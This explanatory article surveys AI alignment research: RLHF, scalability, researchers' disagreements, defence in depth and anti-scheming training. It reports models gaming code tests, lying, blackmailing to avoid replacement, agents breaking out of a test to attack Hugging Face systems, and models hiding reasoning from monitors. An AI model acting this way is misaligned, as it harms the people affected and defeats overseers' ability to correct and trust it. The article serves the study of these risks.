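# Turning AI alignment prototypes into general methods

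## What a general alignment method would have to do

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. This is hard because developers shape a language model's behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well on some measure, and that measure is rarely exactly what they want. If a company rewards its customer-service chatbot for satisfied customers, the chatbot may learn to solve problems or to tell people what they like to hear, since either would raise the score.

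The definition covers only what a system aims at, so an aligned system could still be incompetent or immoral. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the examples of an aligned system that is too stupid to do what its user asks and one that runs a large phishing campaign for a scammer. A further question is whose intentions count. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) framed the problem as creating agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions" and deliberately dealt with one agent and one user. In a commercial product, somebody has to decide whose intentions count, if only by default. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, whose training is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), they were the intentions of about 40 contractors, the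 researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers whose prompts went into the data.

Researchers have found many techniques that improve alignment, but most are prototypes that work in one setting, usually for the team that invented them. A general method is a technique that other people can apply to different systems with predictable results and known limits. The limits matter as much as the results, because people can still use a technique that fails under some conditions if they know what those conditions are, and for most alignment techniques they don't.

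### From raw text to a working assistant

Training a language model starts with pretraining, which used the vast majority of the computing power in the InstructGPT project. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced several more instructions to write stories, which would be a sensible way to continue a page of writing exercises but was useless as an answer.

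Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and most alignment techniques operate at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good replies to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a model trained to imitate human judgement.

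Then the developer deploys the model, either as a chatbot that replies to messages or as an agent. An agent works in a loop: it runs a command, reads the result, and chooses the next step. It may run for hours without anyone watching. Post-training may also continue after release, because developers put out new versions and customers fine-tune models for their own purposes. The effects of an alignment technique therefore have to survive training that someone else designed for another purpose.

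### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The baseline for everything that follows is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. A person watched pairs of clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, but the robot trained with it did a clumsier backflip.

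Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-3, in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts paired with demonstrations of the desired reply. This produced a starting model that at least attempted to answer.

Next they built the scorer. The contractors saw between four and nine replies to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each sitting yielded a good deal of data. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, r. They fitted it to a simple formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

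P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would yield the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training penalises the reward model by −log of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty here is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. If they chose B, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

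In the last step the reward model stands in for the people. The language model receives a prompt, writes a reply, gets a score, and shifts towards replies that score higher. Left alone, this process would go wrong. The reward model has only seen replies of roughly the kind that the starting model produces, so far away from those its scores are guesses, and hard optimisation will find the places where the guesses are too generous. This is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or evaluation signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In its basic form, training maximises the average of

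r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that reply, π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β a number that sets how heavily drift counts.

Suppose β is 0.1. One reply scores 2.0, and training has made it 20 times as likely as before. The natural log of 20 is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net value is 1.7. A more unusual reply scores 3.0, but the model would have to make it a million times as likely as before. Its penalty is about 1.4 and its net value about 1.6, so the more ordinary reply has the higher net value despite its lower score.

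The results were very good by the standards of 2022. Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of the untuned GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took under 2% of the computing power used to pretrain it. But the method had a safety tax, which is the capability, money, speed or engineering effort given up to use a safety method. Scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues, who call this an alignment tax, recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining text back into the last step. They wanted to reduce the tax because a technique with a high one may never be adopted.

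The reward model scores replies only roughly. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the people whose comparisons they were trained on 72% of the time, and the choices of other people 70% of the time. The small difference is some evidence that RLHF does more than memorise the tastes of a few contractors. But the contractors' disagreement also limits the method, since a reward model can hardly be a more reliable guide to good replies than the judgements it was trained on.

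### What the method asks of its judges

RLHF relies on people being able to tell a good reply from a bad one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is a reasonable assumption, since most people can judge a meal they couldn't cook. But they noted that it fails when the answer to a hard question is just yes or no, because checking the answer then takes as much knowledge as giving it. They proposed requiring an explanation as well, on the theory that a person can check an explanation more easily than come up with one.

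The assumption failed in a small way in the very first experiments. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding the object. The evaluator approved, and this approval trained the robot to repeat the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Something milder may have happened with InstructGPT, which sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it did this because they had told contractors to reward humility.

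White lines worked because the researchers could see what the evaluator was missing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) considers cases where nobody can. In one, a future model called GPT-7 proposes a long, complicated series of actions and computer code to help run a business. If no human can follow the plan, no human can tell whether it breaks the law or give it a meaningful thumbs-up, and training on thumbs-up is no longer tied to what people want. In a second case, GPT-7 designs its own successor and claims to have made it safe. Aschenbrenner called the problem of aligning superhuman systems "scalable alignment" and described it as real, unsolved and solvable. He thought researchers could treat it as a machine-learning problem and run experiments on existing models, but that hardly anyone was doing so. He put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people.

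A little over three months later, OpenAI made the same diagnosis its official position, with Aschenbrenner among the contributors. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that existing techniques such as RLHF rely on people supervising AI, that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that the techniques therefore "will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI set up a team to solve the problem within four years, promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, and planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human level to do much of the work. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told Filan (2023) in episode *24* of the AXRP podcast that the belief that RLHF would not scale was widely shared. He put the team's deadline at mid-2027, but the team collapsed before then, according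 to Transformer. Sources told the journalist Kahn, in a 2024 article listed under Gwern's *‘AI safety’ tag*, that OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power.

The claim that RLHF will not scale is inferred from how the method works. Nobody could have tested it directly in 2023, because no system yet outclassed its supervisors across the board. The robot hand is a small example of the mechanism, but it cannot show how quickly the problem worsens as the gap between model and judge widens, or to what extent better tools for the judges would hold it off. OpenAI also noted, in a footnote, that human supervision is only one of the assumptions that could fail. Models might stop generalising well once in use, or learn to detect and undermine the supervision.

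### Two senses of "scalable"

The argument so far concerns capability, which is the older meaning of "scalable" in alignment research. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, explained this meaning in *Scalable AI control*, an early essay on Arbital. He wanted techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable, and he was not satisfied with techniques that need continuous innovation to keep up. The white lines fail that test, since each new way of fooling the camera would need its own fix. His example was an AI party planner that learns from its user's approval. Once it is better at planning parties than the user is, approval rewards plans that look good to the user over those that would actually make a better party.

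Christiano admitted that the definition is imprecise in two ways. Capability does not grow along a single line, so it is unclear exactly what a technique must scale to handle. He suggested starting with foreseeable changes such as faster computers and better optimisation. It is also unclear how much work the scaling is allowed to take, since very few methods carry over to a new kind of system without changes. A fixed amount of effort for each new system would be acceptable, as would a 1% increase in the difficulty of deploying it, but a method that depends on somebody later having an unknown insight would not.

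A technique can also fail by limiting the system's performance. Christiano imagined a car that learns to drive by copying people. However well it learns, it reproduces the human delay in reacting to brake lights. It therefore performs worse than cars whose developers specify the goal (no crashes, a smooth ride, a quick arrival) and let the system work out its own way of driving. In his talk *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) accordingly asked that the aligned version of a system be nearly as efficient as the original. Leike and colleagues likewise wanted a solution to be "economical" as well as "scalable", so that nobody has an incentive to build the unaligned version.

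"Scalable" can also mean that a technique works across many models, tasks and developers. Christiano hints at why this is difficult in his slides, where he notes that every possible AI system poses a different problem. OpenAI had this breadth in mind when it described contributing to the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the Superalignment team's work.

Scalable alignment in the full sense needs methods that keep working both as models grow more capable and as people apply them to new models, tasks and developers. A method can have one of these properties without the other. A technique might suit every chatbot on the market but depend on people reading the output, so it will fail as that output becomes too hard for people to judge. Another might in principle keep a superhuman system honest but require access to the internals of one company's models and a research group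 to interpret them. RLHF is an example of the first kind. It started with simulated robots, moved to language models and then spread to other developers, but several of the people who created it expect it to stop working as models become more capable.

### Five kinds of transfer

A result transfers if it holds in a setting other than the one where it was found. A claim that a technique "generalises" could refer to any of several kinds of transfer, and evidence about one kind is often weak evidence about the others. The five kinds below are a working standard, not an established classification.

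Suppose a small team has a chatbot that answers questions about home cooking and praises every recipe its users send in. The team writes 2,000 pairs of replies, each with one flattering and one frank reply, and trains the chatbot to prefer the frank one. Undeserved praise drops from 60% of replies to 10%, so the technique is a good prototype.

**New data and tasks.** The fix transfers if the chatbot also stops overpraising its users' poems and business plans, which never appeared in the 2,000 pairs. The obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it meets in use. RLHF has a mixed record with such shifts. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data and it often replied in English to the latter. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not measure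 this systematically, and they hand-picked the prompts they show. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the same model offered several theories. The researchers suspect that too few of their training prompts contained false premises.

**Larger models and other model families.** The fix transfers if the same 2,000 pairs also work on a chatbot a hundred times larger, and on one that another company pretrained from scratch. Experiments often vary only the size. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but all of them had the GPT-3 architecture. They also couldn't scale up every part of the method with the model, and used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

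**Another developer's pipeline.** The fix transfers if engineers at a different company, with their own data, training code and product rules, can follow the written instructions and get a similar drop in flattery without the inventors' help. Inventors tend to know things that they never write down. The InstructGPT researchers answered their contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and a second team that copied the published method would not have had those answers. Developers may also differ in how much safety tax they can accept. A loss of two points on a reading test might not trouble the inventors, but it could lead a company to reject the fix if its customers pay for a model that reads well.

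**Later training and agentic use.** The fix transfers if the chatbot stays frank both after another month of training to raise customer ratings and when it becomes an agent that reviews a user's software over several hundred steps. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning doesn't show how the agent would behave, because each training episode ended after one prompt and one reply. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about systems that are much more independent and capable.

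**Models that exceed their supervisors.** The fix transfers if a far more capable model is still frank about a mathematical proof that nobody on the team can follow. In the other four cases (poems, larger chatbots, other companies and agents), a patient person can read the output and count the undeserved compliments. With the proof, the team cannot tell an undeserved compliment from an accurate report, so it can neither write another pair nor measure whether the first 2,000 worked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on existing systems did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, conceded that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman yet. Researchers have had to work with stand-ins, such as weak-to-strong supervision, in which a more capable model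 learns only from a less capable model's labels while the experimenters withhold the correct answers.

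## Why researchers disagree about how much is unsolved

Leike's remark about "easy mode" comes from a mostly optimistic essay, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He calls alignment an unsolved problem that increasingly looks solvable, and says he has never been so hopeful about it. Other researchers have watched much the same models and concluded that nobody has a plan for the part that matters most, and a few think no plan could work. Several of the pessimists agree that today's models behave quite well, but they don't take that as much evidence about how later ones will behave.

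### The case for iteration

For part of 2025 Leike was worried too. Developers were using far more reinforcement learning in post-training, and a model that earns rewards for reaching goals over many steps might learn to pursue goals of its own and hide them. The early models from this period gave reason for concern. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests for its own code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike wrote a memo about the problem for his colleagues at Anthropic, which he now says did not age well.

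Leike changed his mind because of behavioural audits. In an audit, one model is given a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown that the assistant can prevent only by harming people. This model tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike calls audits a very imperfect measure of alignment, but the best to date. On these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the Claude models from May 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5.

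Audit scores might have improved because models learned to recognise audits. Anthropic found that one training dataset made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The model then recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should have misbehaved more. This is a single case, and removing the dataset may have changed other things about the model, but it is better evidence than a good audit score alone. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness explains fairly little of the improvement, though he doesn't vouch for other companies' models.

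Leike's main lesson is that the fixes took little work. To counter agentic misalignment, such as blackmail, Anthropic used some extra demonstrations, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. Leike adds in a footnote that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart.

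None of this shows how to align a system whose work people cannot follow, and Leike does not claim it does. He expects work on such a system to feel like improving a score "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". So he wants researchers to take on the easier task of aligning a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and then hand the rest of the problem to it. They can check that model's work because alignment research is their own field. If people can work out how to align superintelligence, a model at their level can too.

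Much depends on whether people can check automated alignment research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano has predicted that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, and that developers will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. If he is right, researchers may not be able to follow the work of automated researchers for much longer. Leike himself reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, among which he includes automated alignment research.

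Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and still be fine, because they learn from their failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. For example, developers learned what to avoid when xAI's Grok 4 proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Learning from failure works only if no single failure is fatal. Garriga-Alonso thinks none will be, because no new model will be far enough ahead of everything else to seize control. His reasons are that models cost too much to build, improve too slowly during training, and have so far arrived in a very smooth progression.

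Garriga-Alonso also thinks that each generation of models can help to align the next. For most of its training, a new model is less capable than the finished model that came before it, so the older one can supervise it while its values are forming. By induction, if the first model is aligned and every model can align its successor, then they all are. He believes the first step is already done, partly because pretraining on human writing gives models a good understanding of human values before any alignment training. As recently as 2019, prominent researchers were debating whether an AI could learn those values at all. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it, so this removes only one of the obstacles.

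Other researchers have also become more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising more capable models had worked better than he expected, but he expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman.

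### Where the evidence runs out

Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, accepts that current models are quite well aligned. In November 2025 he argued that this does little to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, because researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problems. People can still understand what the models do, he wrote. The misaligned models were easy to catch, since they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning or did something as crude as blackmail. Developers had also done little training on long-term, real-world goals, such as running a profitable business. Such training would directly reward a model for gathering money and influence and for staying switched on.

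Hubinger also doubts that developers will always see failures they can learn from. In Garriga-Alonso's example, a bridge collapses and everyone can see it. Hubinger's main fear is a misaligned model that helps design its successor and quietly makes that successor loyal to the misaligned model. The model could do this without being powerful enough to take over anything, and its developers would think the research had gone well.

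He also doesn't expect the gap between successive models to stay small. He argues that it keeps growing because progress is exponential. Whether it grows depends on the unit, though. If successive models can do tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gaps grow from one hour to two to four, but each gap is still one doubling. The induction depends on the older model being able to catch the newer one's mistakes, and neither way of counting shows whether it still can.

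Hubinger thinks it quite possible that things will work out, but in September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not obviously on course to find one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These statements contradict Leike less than they seem to, because his plan, which Hubinger likes, is for getting help with superintelligence and leaves the helper to solve the problem itself.

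Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees generalisation as the core difficulty. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) he separates goal alignment (trying to accomplish the goal somebody sets) from value alignment (holding general principles and acting reasonably on them in unclear or unfamiliar situations). He cares more about value alignment in the long run, because smarter systems will face situations less and less like those in their training.

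Pachocki sees weaknesses in both of the main methods developers use. The first is to score a model's behaviour against a written specification during reinforcement learning, which works very well on average but is brittle in situations the training did not cover. The second is to steer a model towards the well-behaved parts of what it learned in pretraining. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it may learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to fit them.

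Pachocki's example of brittleness is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, quoted in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), some agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and carried on, and one reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it". Pachocki notes that the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

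Garriga-Alonso could fairly cite the labs' response to the break-outs as an example of learning from failure. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-outs about a week apart, and that both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Pachocki says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the break-outs came half a year after Leike wrote of "solid evidence" that developers could manage misalignment while scaling up reinforcement learning, and they are evidence against that claim. Pachocki himself concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

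Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, gave the bleakest account in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that reposted the lectures, says he thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

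This could happen because a penalty can only apply to cheating that somebody detects. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 6 points and a cheat earns 10, with a 20-point penalty if the developer catches it. A crude cheat the developer catches half the time earns 0 on average, so training discourages it. A subtler one the developer catches one time in ten earns 8 on average, which beats honesty. With these numbers, the penalty works only if the developer catches more than 20% of every kind of cheat the model can come up with. Some experimental evidence also supports the worry. Großmann cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal what it is doing.

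This affects how to read Leike's figures. The measured rate would fall to zero whether Anthropic's fixes taught Claude to stop blackmailing people or to misbehave in ways that the auditor misses. The Opus 4.5 result favours the first explanation, but only for one model. Stronger evidence would have to come from tests that played no part in the training.

Christiano describes the available fixes as promising but partial. He says the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes for much better odds because they won't go that fast. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He has no mathematical model for such estimates and calls them subjective opinion.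 Infobae also cites Gizmodo's sceptical point that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider nothing else.

Much of Christiano's disagreement with Garriga-Alonso is about how fast AI will improve. Garriga-Alonso expects smooth progress with time to correct mistakes. Christiano thinks AI systems may soon take over much of the work of improving AI. In an interview excerpted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he said that people would quite likely lose the ability to control the systems at some point during a rapid run-up to superintelligence. Developers can't learn much from a failure if the next three generations of models arrive before anyone has finished investigating it.

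The published probabilities are hard to compare because they are for different events. Dalrymple's 5–8% is for human extinction, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for AI killing everyone within the next decade, and Christiano's figures are for a loss of control, which people might survive. Even the optimistic numbers are high by the standards of other technologies. Stuart Russell, author of a standard AI textbook, thinks safe AI is possible, but he told an audience in December 2025 that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

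### Whether a general solution can exist

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks the search for a general solution is misguided. He argues, in part, that nobody can say what AI should be aligned to. People's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Aligning a system to its developers' and users' intentions avoids some of this problem, provided somebody writes the intentions down before release. Otherwise, as Großmann points out, people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended after the fact.

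His more technical argument is about verification. He cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network, a basic kind of neural network, satisfies an alignment property on every possible input. This means that no known method always gives the answer in a reasonable time as the network grows. For systems powerful enough to run any computation, Agarwal proves that the question is undecidable, meaning that no method can always answer it, even with unlimited time. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system's behaviour when the range of inputs is unlimited.

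Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he writes that a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie to achieve its goals. Both rules fit every observation made before that date, so no earlier test could show which one the model had learned. Arvan argues that there are always infinitely many misaligned rules like the second, so researchers who think they are making progress are mistaken.

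The number of misaligned rules that fit the training data matters much less than how likely training is to produce one of them. If the number alone were reason for distrust, we couldn't trust a bus driver either, since twenty years of safe driving can't rule out that she will deliberately crash next week. People still get on the bus because they have good reason to think such drivers are extremely rare.

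Arvan's better argument is that an AI system may be able to detect when it is being watched. A model with a goal its developers would forbid has a reason to hide that goal until it can pursue it without being stopped, and no lab can safely give a model real power over humanity to test what it would do. If training tends to produce models that reason this way, the deceptive rule is a serious possibility. But Leike and Hubinger disagree about whether training does this, and that is an empirical question a proof can't answer.

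The computational results don't rule out a general method either, because they concern the worst case. Programmers face the same undecidability with ordinary software, and they handle it by keeping the critical parts simple enough to verify and testing the rest. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The proofs rule out a procedure that could certify any system for every condition it might meet. A general method needs only predictable results and known limits, which it can have without that guarantee.

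Großmann agrees that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications, but objects that rare failures add up at scale. If a model does something seriously wrong once in every million tasks, and people give it a billion tasks a day, it will do something seriously wrong a thousand times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what goes wrong, and on whether developers can estimate such rare failures before release, which is difficult. Excessive praise for a thousand users' cooking would do little harm, but a thousand attacks on other companies' servers would be a disaster, especially if some of the failures spread from one system to another.

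Models that behave well individually may also not behave well together. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a document of principles that Anthropic wrote. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on the ethical criteria. The Hugging Face agent that pointed to its peers' behaviour may be another example. Großmann acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the individual agents were well aligned to begin with, and the same is true of the Hugging Face case.

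Arvan allows that AI systems could become "adequately aligned" the way people do, through police, military and social practices that deter and correct misbehaviour. This is a version of approximate alignment combined with other safeguards.

### Whether safeguards fail together

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. No single safeguard has to be perfect, because an accident happens only when all of them fail at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the failures always share a cause, all three fail together once in a hundred, and two of the safeguards add nothing. Even if just one failure in ten comes from a condition that defeats all three, they fail together about once in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent.

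The reply that approximate alignment is enough therefore depends on whether alignment techniques fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked at seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions would give each a real chance of failing. The conditions were:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax;
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
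- models become deceptive early in their development;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- emergent misalignment occurs, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions likely to defeat it | Unclear |
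|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge a model's outputs | Capability jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation | None |
| RLAIF | An AI judges them, using written principles | The same five and collusion | None |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A weaker supervisor labels data for a stronger model | The same five and collusion | None |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation | Safety tax |
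| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal states linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation | None |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | Safety tax, bad generalisation | Deception, collusion |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Safety tax | Capability jumps, collusion |

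The last column includes conditions on which Dung and Mai's summary and their detailed discussion disagree.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong supervision share almost all their failure modes. Of the seven failure conditions, five would threaten all three methods. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the methods' common origin, since all three add feedback to the same kind of pretrained model and assume that judging a task is easier than doing it. The methods are also cheap and fit easily into existing training. A developer who combined them and multiplied their failure rates to estimate the chance of all three failing would badly underestimate the risk.

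The techniques whose weaknesses differ most from those of the others are also the hardest to use. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the failure conditions, but Dung and Mai expect them to be so expensive, or to reduce performance so much, that competing companies would be unlikely to adopt them. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because debate should withstand early deception and representation engineering should withstand most of what defeats debate. As far as they know, though, nobody has built debate into a state-of-the-art general system. Bad generalisation would defeat every technique except Scientist AI, including this pair. That fits Pachocki's view that generalisation is the fundamental challenge.

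Dung and Mai describe their study as exploratory. They reasoned about each technique from the literature and ran no experiments. They also didn't estimate how likely each condition is, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail on different occasions. More importantly for the "good enough" reply, they left out monitoring, safety testing and controls on what a deployed model can do, all of which might catch problems that training misses.

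Some of these appear to share weaknesses with training. Großmann cites a study by Kale and colleagues, who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being observed. A deceptive model could therefore get past its training and its monitor for the same reason. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it. Limits on which computers an agent can reach do not depend on its honesty in the same way, but the July agents got past some of those too.

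A commenter on Leike's essay raised the same problem about his plan to automate alignment research. Human scientists catch one another's errors because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and then approve it when checking each other's work.

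## Training models to hold principles and values

Dung and Mai compared alignment techniques and found that all but one were vulnerable to bad generalisation. RLHF is vulnerable because people judge one reply at a time, and the model has to infer what their judgements have in common. Several newer techniques therefore try to control how a model generalises from its training, as well as which replies it gives.

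### Written principles

The obvious approach is to write the principles down. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer harmful prompts, criticise its answers using a written principle, and rewrite them. They fine-tuned the model on the rewrites, then had a model pick the better of two replies according to the principles. These picks replaced human judgements of harm in training the reward model. This method takes far less human labelling than RLHF, and anyone can read the rules. But the finished model may not have learned the rules themselves, because it learned only from the replies they produced.

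*Deliberative Alignment*, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024, describes a way to train a model to apply safety rules in its reasoning. The researchers gave a model the text of a safety policy and collected answers whose written reasoning applied it. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so the model had to memorize the policy. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using a judge that had access to the policy. The trained models were better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and refused fewer harmless requests.

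Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, from January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should behave as Anthropic wants. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands why a rule exists can apply it sensibly in cases the wording doesn't cover. That would help with Pachocki's complaint that written specifications are brittle. To test whether the explanations have any effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same rules and give the reasons to only one.

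### Training against scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried deliberative alignment on a harder problem, scheming. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, defines scheming as secretly pursuing misaligned goals. Nobody can observe that directly, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They wrote a short specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception, then trained o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, to reason about it before acting. They did this first by fine-tuning the models on examples and then with reinforcement learning.

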